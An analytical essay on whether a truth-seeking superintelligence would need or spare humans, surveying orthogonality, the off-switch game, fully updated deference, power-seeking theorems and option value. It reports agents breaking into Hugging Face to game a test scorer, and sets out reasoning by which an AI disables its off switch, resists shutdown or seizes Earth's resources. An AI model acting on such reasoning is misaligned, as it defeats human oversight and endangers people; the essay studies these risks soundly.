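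A tourist map of London shows the museums. The Underground map shows the stations but distorts the distances between them, and a geologist's map shows clay and gravel instead. All three can be accurate, but none is the definitive map of London, and a map that showed everything would be useless.

According to Longino (2022), in *Science and the Common Good*, Kitcher's main change of mind was to reject the idea of a single standard of scientific significance. On his account, some questions matter because people can use the answers, others because people are curious about them, and others because they help to answer the first two kinds. For example, few people care about squid nerves for their own sake, but Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a squid nerve fibre thick enough to put an electrode inside to work out how nerves carry signals.

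Values can guide the choice of questions without deciding the answers. A society's concerns may determine whether anyone studies smoking and lung cancer, but smoking causes lung cancer either way. An AI could therefore take its questions from people and still be as devoted to the truth as Musk wants.

Kitcher thinks the public should have a say in what scientists study and how people apply the results, but not in scientists' methods. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of his later book, *Science in a Democratic Society*, he also thinks we should defer to experts on matters of fact, but that nobody is an expert on value judgements. If he is right, a superintelligence might know far better than we do how to cure malaria or map the ocean floor, but have no special authority to say which should come first.

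This doesn't guarantee humans a permanent role, because Kitcher is asking how science should serve people, and an AI might not be trying to serve them. If significance depends on someone's interests, an AI with its own interests already has a standard for judging it. The superintelligence that wanted only cheesecake would find the chemistry of sugar very significant and the history of Rome irrelevant. An AI that wanted compression progress, Schmidhuber's measure of interest, would soon give up on sums and the digits of pi without a person telling it they were dull, because a short program can generate them all.

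A superintelligence would need humans to tell it what is worth understanding only if its goal refers to them, for example because its makers told it to find out whatever people consider worth knowing. One might object that without human guidance it could spend a billion years on things that don't matter. If there is no single correct standard of significance, those things are unimportant only by our standard, and the AI has made no mistake by its own. If there is one, a superintelligence might discover it without our help, as it might discover a law of physics.

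Even then, an AI might not need people for long. A librarian who has bought books for the same village for twenty years seldom has to ask what people want to read. But human interests change. In 1650, learned men thought it important to calculate the date of the Creation, and an AI that had learned its standard from them would now be out of date. So an AI that wanted to answer living people's questions would have a reason to keep listening to them.

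A superintelligence might be able to predict people's answers, though. Kitcher's ideal depends on what people would agree to study if they understood the facts and took one another's needs seriously, not on a simple vote. Humanity has never held such a discussion and probably never will, but a superintelligence might work out what people would decide. An AI that only wanted to answer people's questions could also make its job easier by persuading them to ask simpler ones.

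### Can a search for truth produce good values?

If searching for the truth led to good values by itself, nobody would have to teach an AI what matters. Patel objected to this idea by pointing out that communist scientists in the Soviet Union and Nazi scientists in Germany had discovered new physics. He said he wouldn't want the communist ones to become more and more powerful.

Musk replied that being stuck in a system doesn't mean you believe in it. He gave the example of the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Musk said the Nazis nearly executed von Braun for saying he was interested in reaching the Moon, not in building weapons. Patel answered that von Braun then helped the Nazis. Musk said that people who can't escape a system will do their physics within it.

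Von Braun is a poor example for Musk. The Gestapo did arrest him in 1944, partly over remarks about space travel, but released him after about two weeks. He had joined the Nazi party and the SS, and he visited the underground factory where concentration camp prisoners built his V-2 rockets and thousands of them died. He knew many truths, including some about the factory, and still continued his work.

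Patel's other example, Werner Heisenberg, is weak too. Patel called him an enthusiastic Nazi, but Heisenberg never joined the party, and historians still argue about his motives. Pascual Jordan would have been a better example, since he helped found quantum mechanics and joined the party and its stormtroopers in 1933.

Musk could have mentioned Andrei Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb but began to campaign against nuclear testing after estimating how many people the fallout would eventually kill. Finding out the truth led him to behave better because he already cared about strangers. An official who didn't care could have read the same estimate and approved the next test.

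When Patel asked whether Grok would seek the truth about physics, maths or science, Musk said "Everything." If that includes right and wrong, his hope depends on four claims:

- Moral truths exist, whatever anyone happens to want.
- A superintelligence could find them.
- Knowing them would move it to act on them.
- They would tell it to keep humans and treat them well.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls the first three moral realism, moral cognitivism and moral internalism. Philosophers disagree about all of them, and he calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out.

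The third claim is easy to overlook. Häggström imagines a superintelligence that wants only to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, and reply that it cares only about Go. Moral knowledge would stop it only if that knowledge also motivated it to act morally.

David Hume thought that no belief can motivate action by itself, so someone who believes that a glass contains poison will put it down only if he also wants to live. This would support the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, but Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, he argues, an AI might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Its mind might also be so alien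 that nothing in it corresponds to our beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also considers the possibility that some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them. He says a machine could still be a superb planner while lacking the faculty needed to understand them. This reply protects the thesis by using "intelligence" in a narrow sense. But Bostrom defines a superintelligence as exceeding humans in practically every field, and a machine that couldn't understand something humans can would not seem to meet that definition.

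### The critics of orthogonality

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, base their objection on that gap. They think the usual argument that AI threatens humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape our control is about general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. The claim that intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching any given goal. They accept both claims but deny that the two can be combined into a valid argument.

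Their reason is that a general intelligence can step back from a task and reconsider its goal. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. People also reconsider much larger goals, sometimes for moral reasons, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind more capable than ours couldn't do the same.

Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary Go program. Those who fear AI suppose that the program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this limit arbitrary, because they see no reason why a program that can think about banks and bribery couldn't also think about ethics.

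Häggström replies that the program wouldn't stop. It could consider any thought a human can, but it wouldn't have to agree with it. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

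He makes a similar point about changing goals. An AI that wants paperclips would judge any new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, so it would nearly always keep the old one, just as Omohundro's chess machine would resist having to play checkers. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI switches to preserving ecosystems. If the first AI does switch, the more powerful one promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The first AI would agree because switching would lead to more paperclips.

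This is a good answer to the claim that reflection must improve a mind's goals. Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence could think about ethics, but they don't explain what would make it care. When people give up a goal after reflection, they usually do so because they care about something else, as the chess player cares about the child.

But Häggström admits that his argument is partly circular. He assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal, which would be wrong if moral truths could change the goals of any mind that understood them. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, suggests a middle case, according to Häggström, in which reflection might lead minds to one of a limited number of stable goals, some good for us and some not. Developers would then have to start an AI close enough to a good goal for it to settle there.

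Real AIs may not have a single, simple goal like making paperclips, because developers train them on a mixture of things. An AI with several conflicting aims might change a great deal as it resolved them. This strengthens Müller and Cannon's argument against Häggström's example, but we still wouldn't know in which direction the AI would change.

### What morality might say about us

The fourth claim could fail even if the other three were true. Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, considers what would happen if the correct morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which says we should maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. A superintelligence that acted on it might turn all available matter into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the AI would turn our atoms into hedonium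 too.

Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI would convert almost the whole accessible universe but leave the Milky Way to us. The AI would give up only one galaxy out of roughly a hundred billion. However, Häggström describes this as a choice for people who can still decide what values to give the AI. An AI that strictly followed hedonistic utilitarianism would convert the Milky Way too.

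Müller and Cannon think some arguments favour the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate extinction and say it might not involve harming anyone. So even these critics of orthogonality don't claim that a morally perfect AI would preserve humanity.

Some people in the field already doubt that it should. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all, since humans may not be the final form of intelligent life. They also cite a New York Times report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

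Yudkowsky and Soares say they too care about minds of every kind, including ones that run on transistors. They object that a happy future "doesn't come free, packaged with any sufficiently smart mind". Most possible minds, they argue, wouldn't share their concern for other minds, so a superintelligence might fill the galaxies with something that neither feels nor values anything we would recognise.

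### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Designers could give an AI the goal of doing what people want, without telling it exactly what that is, instead of hoping that it will discover good values. The AI would then need people in order to learn what they want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a simple model. A robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human. It can go ahead, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the human its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

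Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If she knows which it is, she will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so the expected value of deferring to her is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, so it should leave the switch alone. It learns from the human's decision whether the action is good, and gains from this just as the farmer gained from testing her soil. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with this goal never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human who knows what the action is worth to her. It does strictly better as long as it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

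The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9. If the delay or effort of deferring reduces that value by more than 0.1, the robot does better by going ahead.

Human mistakes matter more as well. In this example, the robot should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is:

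| Chance that the action is good | Value of going ahead | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. A superintelligence might come to think that all of us, like the toddler, know too little to be trusted with one.

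They also found a formula for cases where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to defer = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the chance that the human allows the action. E[π′] is the average rate at which that chance rises as the action gets better for her, which roughly measures her judgement. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random. The robot defers when its uncertainty and her good judgement together outweigh that loss.

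Later work extends the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve to allow any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that if the human is imperfectly rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch.

Designers can't simply make a robot as unsure as possible, because then it wouldn't know which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Companies that want useful robots would have a reason to make them more confident.

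### What happens when it has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is an important limit, because a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then choose for itself.

Suppose the robot still thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the action is good, but the human judges wrongly 5% of the time. Deferring to her is then worth 5.5. If the robot could find out the answer for certain by studying people, that would be worth 5.9, after subtracting 0.1 for the studying, so it would do better to keep her away from the switch while it studied.

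This is the problem of fully updated deference, which Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have raised. An AI defers to people because they know something it doesn't, so it loses that reason once it has learned everything it can from them. It may stop deferring even sooner, because if it expects to know better than we do next year, it has a reason to keep us from switching it off today.

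That would be harmless if the AI had learned the right thing, because it would do what we wanted, but it might have learned something slightly different, which would be dangerous. Scott Alexander gives a deliberately silly example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, but doesn't know what it is. The humans argue that it should let them switch it off, because they will at least use the right colour. The AI asks them what the colour is, and when they say red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

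The AI in this story does need humans, but only for one fact. More realistic errors would be harder to spot. Suppose an AI assumes that people's actions always show what they want, and it watches a man who keeps smoking while saying he wishes he could stop. The more cigarettes he lights, the surer it becomes that he wants them. If it assigned zero probability to people acting against their own wishes, no evidence would change its mind.

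Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors and the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, defended the approach to Alexander. He said that asking a machine to work out human values is real progress, even if someone still has to design how it learns them. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but a programmer can write a procedure for finding it and prove that the procedure works. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress towards an AI that wouldn't need correcting, but denied that it would make an AI with a faulty procedure let anyone correct it.

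Russell also maintained that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper. He said it should start with weak assumptions about what people want and move gradually towards an answer. If those assumptions don't rule out what people actually want, more evidence should bring the AI closer to it. On this view, Alexander's AI goes wrong because its designers never allowed for the possibility that people don't want a universe of paperclips.

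That is a fair criticism of the example, but it makes the designers' task very demanding. They would have to allow for everything people might want, and for all the ways people fail to act on it. Yudkowsky argues that an off switch is supposed to protect us when designers make this kind of mistake. Making the AI permanently unsure wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI that could learn nothing from our decisions would have no reason to respect them.

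The AI's makers could still use the time before it has finished learning to notice mistakes and improve the way it learns. Human preferences are complicated, so it might remain unsure about many of them for years. The makers could also have a weaker system learn what people want first, and examine its conclusions before giving them to any system powerful enough to stop people from switching it off.

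## Would an AI that wants to understand the universe leave humans alone?

An AI that had no use for people might ignore them, but it could still harm them by taking the land, metal and sunlight they depend on. In the same way, a logger who never thinks about beetles is more dangerous to them than a hiker is, because he takes the trees they live in. Whether a superintelligence would leave humans alone therefore depends partly on what it would want with those resources.

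Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, a claim known as instrumental convergence. If he is right, an AI that wanted to understand the universe would try to survive and to get more resources. It might also pursue these for longer than most agents would, because understanding the universe has no obvious end point, unlike a goal such as building a bridge.

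### What understanding would consume

A wider telescope can make out smaller details. A visible-light telescope would have to be nearly 6,000 kilometres wide, almost half the diameter of the Earth, to see features 10 kilometres across on a planet ten light-years away. An array of small mirrors spread over the same distance would need much less glass, but would collect less light and take longer to produce each picture.

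Computers need energy. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules under the laws of physics. The sunlight that reaches the Earth could therefore power about 6 × 10^37 erasures a second. If each operation erased one bit, that would be 60 million times as many operations as Schmidhuber thinks ten billion human brains can perform together.

A computer that rarely erased anything could use far less energy, but it would still need matter. The online essay *On eating the sun* cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated the limits of a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". Its maximum speed is proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is in the form of mass. An AI that wanted as much computing power as possible would therefore look for mass, and the Sun contains nearly all the mass within four light-years of us.

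Even a question in pure mathematics might lead an AI to take over the Earth. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) recalls an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who imagined a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of this conjecture from 1859 would tell us a lot about how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine might decide to turn the planet, and everyone on it, into computers.

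The Riemann hypothesis says that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line. Mathematicians have checked more than ten trillion of them, and a single exception would disprove it. But if the hypothesis is true, a machine could check solutions forever without proving it. It would need a proof, and since it couldn't know in advance how much computing that would take, more computers would seem useful until it found a proof.

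*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that a machine that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, because there is always another digit. Understanding the universe is more like calculating pi than proving one theorem, which is a task that ends. Later discoveries might matter less to the AI than early ones, but as long as they mattered at all, it would have a use for more equipment.

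### Making the universe simpler

Mowshowitz points out that the AI could also change the universe to make it easier to understand, and that we would not want most of the changes that would do this.

Suppose the AI measures its success by the share of things it can explain, and it can explain 900 out of 1,000. The other 100 would probably include human beings. The AI could study all 100 for centuries, or it could destroy them and reach 100% immediately.

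Counting the number of things explained, rather than the share, would remove that incentive. But the AI could then raise its score by filling space with new things that were easy to explain, such as crystals. A goal that covered the past as well as the present would be safer, because the AI would still have to explain people after they were gone, which would be harder without living people to study.

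Musk obviously means that an AI should understand the universe without destroying what is in it. But the developers would have to express what he means in a form they could use for training, and xAI has already struggled to do that with truth-seeking.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Leaving the Earth alone might cost so little that the AI wouldn't mind. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight as wide as itself, while the Sun's light spreads out over a sphere. The Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere, where R is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun:

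share = πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6,371 km)² ÷ (4 × (149,600,000 km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, of which the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17, or 4.5 parts in ten billion. Humanity's power stations, engines and stoves use power equal to about one part in 8,500 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Human bodies run on roughly 100 watts each, so eight billion of them use the equivalent of about one part in 200,000.

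An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth. If it took the Sun apart to use its mass, it could light the Earth artificially instead. The fusion fuel needed to do that for a billion years would be about four trillionths of the Sun's mass.

But the AI might be short of something other than energy, and the Earth's share of other resources is much larger:

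| Resource | The Earth's share |
|---|---|
| The Sun's energy output | 4.5 parts in ten billion |
| Mass of the Sun and planets together | 3 parts in a million |
| Mass of all the planets | 0.2% |
| Mass of the four rocky planets | half |

If the AI needed rock and metal for its telescopes and couldn't yet mine the giant planets or the Sun, it would give up about half of the best supply by sparing the Earth, and that half has all the mines and factories.

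Humans would also be a risk to the AI. If leaving them free meant a one-in-a-million chance that they would build a rival AI that took everything, the expected loss would be more than 2,000 times the value of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The AI could remove most of this risk without killing anyone by taking control of the world's computers and chip factories, but it would not be leaving humans alone.

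### Who would pay a small price?

In his 2017 essay, Schmidhuber emphasises how little AIs would have to gain on Earth. Our "thin film of biosphere" catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and robots could find far more to use in space. But he also expects robot factories to transform the whole solar system, which includes the Earth, and this makes his argument less reassuring.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay from an online forum, makes a better case by arguing that an AI trained on human writing might also care about us slightly. Most people wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were completely safe and took almost no resources, and an AI might feel the same way about humanity.

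The essay also argues that we might be better off if the AI didn't need us, since it would then have no reason to exploit us as people exploit farm animals.

Even in the future this essay describes, where people might live very well, AIs would keep nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could reach, and humans would never regain control.

Yudkowsky objects that nobody pays for something they don't want, however low the price. His example is the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion at the time. The Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but he won't do it just because he can.

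The comparison is slightly unfair to Arnault, who has given large sums to charity. He would also go broke if everyone asked him for $77, whereas there is only one humanity for an AI to save. He might well pay $77 to stop an intelligent species from going extinct. But he would do that because he cared at least a little about the species, so Yudkowsky is still right that the size of the solar system matters only if the AI has some reason to want us in it.

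Musk's AI would have a reason to leave humans alone only while they interested it. After that, it would still gain slightly by taking the 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light that reach Earth.

### Goals that would change the result

An AI that had everything it wanted might leave the Earth alone, but even a goal that sounds limited may never be completely satisfied. Suppose an AI only wants to find out what dark matter is, and is 99.9999% sure that it has the right answer. By turning the Earth into detectors, it could become 99.99999% sure. The improvement is less than one in a million, but if the AI cares about nothing else, it has no reason to forgo it.

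Its developers could instead tell it to become 99% sure and then stop. It would have no reason to convert the Earth after that, but that goal wouldn't rule out converting the Earth beforehand, since doing so would make it more than 99% sure. The developers would also have to limit the energy and materials it could use, or give it a preference for methods that change little else.

Slight concern for humans could also be enough for an AI to spare them, depending on what the AI is short of. Suppose it values humanity's survival at one millionth of everything it could achieve with the whole solar system. If energy limits its research, humanity's survival is worth over 2,000 times as much to it as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so it should spare us. But if mass is the limit, the AI would rather have the Earth's material, which is three millionths of the solar system's total.

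Even then, it wouldn't have to kill anyone. If it gave each person a thousand tonnes of living space in orbit, housing eight billion people would take about a billionth of the Earth's mass. So an AI that cared slightly about us might evacuate us and dismantle the planet.

Scanning people would take even fewer resources. In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one comment describes an AI that saves more by not even doing that. It keeps only genetic data and internet archives, and restarts humanity from them later. This would preserve humanity in a sense, but everyone now alive would be dead. Another commenter calls the balance very fragile, because an AI that valued us slightly less would let us die out, and one that valued us slightly more would share power with us.

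Whether an AI left humans alone would also depend on how patient it was. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay would reduce the volume of space an AI could ever reach by about one part in five billion. A patient AI could therefore spend a few years moving its factories off the Earth and lose very little. An AI that cared much more about this year's discoveries than about those of the distant future would start by using the Earth's metal, because it is nearest.

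### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues asked whether seeking power helps with most goals, or whether people expect machines to seek it only because people do. They imagined an agent that moves between a fixed number of states and gets a reward in each. In one of these states the agent is shut down, and it can never leave that state.

Suppose the agent can stay forever in one of three states: shutdown, the library or the garden. The rewards are 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which state has which. There are six ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two. An agent that wants the best average reward in the long run will therefore avoid shutdown in four of the six, even if it doesn't fear death. If it had 999 other states to choose from, shutdown would be best in only one case in a thousand.

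Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The factor at the front turns the total into a kind of average per step.

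If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other place and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if one state offers a copy of every option another state offers, it is more valuable than the other under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as it is less valuable. Under some extra conditions, moving towards the state with more options is also the best choice at least as often as moving towards the other. In Pac-Man, for example, being eaten by a ghost would be bad for most goals a player could have, even those unrelated to the score.

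These results depend on several assumptions:

- There are only finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent always makes the best possible choice.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, although developers try to choose good ones.

Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from perfect agents to agents that learn their behaviour.

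Gaining power also isn't always the best way to reach a goal. Turner and colleagues describe one case in which an action leads to more power than the alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but is the better choice for only a third of goals. They say they haven't proved that a superintelligence would seek power, and they only conjecture that such an agent would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

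If we know that an AI wants to understand the universe, we don't have to count possible goals. Other things being equal, it would resist being switched off, because it couldn't learn anything afterwards. We can't tell from the theorems whether it would learn more by taking resources from people.

### The critics of the theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would go so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Each claim could be true without the next. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

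Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state can seek power without destroying its competitors, partly because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

Both comparisons are convincing because we know that people have scruples. They show that an AI with several values might not sacrifice everything to one of them. But an AI that cared only about understanding would have no scruples unless somebody gave them to it.

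Thorstad also attacks the mathematics, using an imaginary place called Dreamland. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, which the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does nothing but count sheep. Dreamland now offers more options than the outside world, so by the theorem, most agents should go there. If they would, we could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because the options in Dreamland are all much alike, then we can't learn much about real agents by counting their options.

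This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict what an AI with unknown goals will do. But it doesn't apply to Musk's AI, which would refuse to enter Dreamland because it couldn't learn anything about the universe there.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from random desires and finds that rational agents would tend to leave less to chance, keep their present desires and choose options that give them more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include resources. He concludes that these findings support the fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

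According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might not keep an AI's options open, because the AI would have fewer agents to interact with. That is possible, but free people are hard to predict, so the bias against leaving things to chance might favor disempowering us.

The obvious reply to Gallow is that developers don't choose goals at random. If they did, an agent that wanted the Earth covered in computers would be no more likely than one that wanted it free of them, so the two would cancel out. But developers want machines that can do difficult work. Such work usually takes resources, and understanding the universe certainly does.

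*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the original argument. It argues that instrumental convergence predicts an agent's behaviour better if the agent has a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

Suppose an agent will get one of a hundred possible futures by default, and we don't know how it ranks them. If it gains a little power, it can swap its default for any of three others, and there is a 75% chance that it will prefer at least one of them. If it gains absolute power, it can choose any of the hundred, and the chance that it will prefer at least one to the default rises to 99%. A small drawback or scruple might deter it from seeking a little power, but absolute power would offer something better than the default for nearly any goal. A superintelligence is the kind of agent most likely to be able to gain absolute power.

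### Would it keep its goal?

Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author question another item on Bostrom's list in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They deny that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. A woman who wants to run a marathon but never trains is irrational, because she isn't taking the means to something she wants. If she stops wanting to run it and then stops training, she isn't making that mistake, because she no longer has the goal when she neglects the means. They argue that an AI that abandoned its goal would be no more irrational than she would be in the second case.

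A critic of the paper replies that AIs may well judge the future by their present values. As a formula, such an AI would maximise:

expected value of the sum, over all future times t, of V_now(state of the world at t)

If an AI that judged each future by its current goal wanted to understand the universe, it would refuse to switch to counting sheep, just as Omohundro's chess machine would resist having to play checkers. An AI that judged each future by the goal it would have at the time might agree to switch, because counting sheep is easier than understanding the universe. The critic thinks we will probably build the first kind, because humans are roughly like that, current AIs seem to be a bit like that, and we have no good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't.

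The dispute affects Musk's hopes more than his critics' fears. Ward, Semler and their co-author don't deny that an AI would want to survive or acquire resources while it had a goal. But if they are right, a curious AI would have no instrumental reason to stay curious or, if it cared about humans, to keep caring about them.

Another objection, from Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, is that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to serve a goal. If serving a goal means making the agent more likely to achieve it, then nothing serves the goal of understanding the universe *completely*, because no mind inside the universe can store a full description of it. More computers wouldn't raise the chance above zero. The convergence argument applies only if understanding comes in degrees. Musk presumably means that it does, since otherwise his mission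 would be hopeless.

### A test case from July 2026

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises stories about dangerous AI for usually treating it as a single optimiser with one overriding goal. Chatbots, by contrast, choose their answers partly at random from plausible continuations of a conversation. That is true of chatbots, but companies now also build agents that work on one task for days.

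In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents most often said they did this to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

This shows that AI agents can pursue knowledge in ways that harm others who have nothing to do with their task. The agents only had to believe that Hugging Face's systems contained something useful; they didn't have to be hostile towards the company. The incident also casts doubt on one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. He takes such answers as evidence that language models understand our intentions too well to pursue a badly worded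 goal regardless of the consequences. But OpenAI's agents did things that nobody at the company intended, and a model can give a good answer to a moral question without acting on it.

The incident is much weaker evidence about curiosity. Like the saffron farmer with her soil, the agents wanted to understand the scorer because it would help them get something else. They weren't superintelligent, and the test had encouraged them to look for weaknesses in computer systems. We also can't learn from a break-in whether an AI would take land or sunlight that people need to live.

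The agents' stated reasons may not have been their real ones either. Greenblatt says nearly all the data came from a single week. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the data, although that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice the model lying, but weren't confident they would have.

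## Does uncertainty give a superintelligence a reason to keep humans?

An AI with no use for humans today might not know whether it will have a use for them later. If it kept them, it could still get rid of them later, but if it wiped them out and then discovered that it needed them, it might have no way to get them back. So even an AI that doesn't care about people might be better off waiting. This may be the best argument that a superintelligence would keep humans, because it only requires the AI to be unsure whether it will ever need them.

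### The value of waiting

Economists developed this argument to decide what to do with wild land. The chance to learn more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible step, as Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry showed in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, the argument depends on uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and something to learn by waiting.

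An AI deciding what to do with humanity could meet all three conditions. Suppose keeping humans costs it 1 unit of resources per period, for two periods. There is a 0.05 chance that they hold information worth 100 to it, and it will find out at the start of the second period. If they don't, it will stop paying for them. The value of keeping them for now is:

−1 + 0.05 × (100 − 1) = 3.95

Destroying humans immediately is worth 0, so the AI should wait. But there is a 95% chance that it will then decide they are useless and destroy them anyway.

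The 3.95 is the option value of preservation, the expected benefit of keeping something irreplaceable until one knows whether it is worth having. If the AI had to decide now for both periods, keeping humans would be worth 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 3. The other 0.95 comes from being able to learn before deciding, and Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two measures differ.

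The prospect of learning matters most when humans are unlikely to be useful. If the chance that they are useful were 1.5%, keeping them for both periods would lose 0.5, but keeping them for one period and then deciding whether to continue would gain 0.485. An AI that ignored the possibility of learning would therefore destroy humanity by mistake.

If keeping humans takes few resources, a much smaller chance that they are useful is enough to justify it. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Suppose the gain is a billionth, and humans might know something that would increase everything the AI achieves by 1%. The AI should then keep them if the chance that they know it is greater than one in ten million. Even a superintelligence might find it hard to be confident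 that the chance is lower than that. However, it could give up much more than a billionth by sparing the Earth if it were short of metal or feared that people would build a rival.

### A letter to a superintelligence

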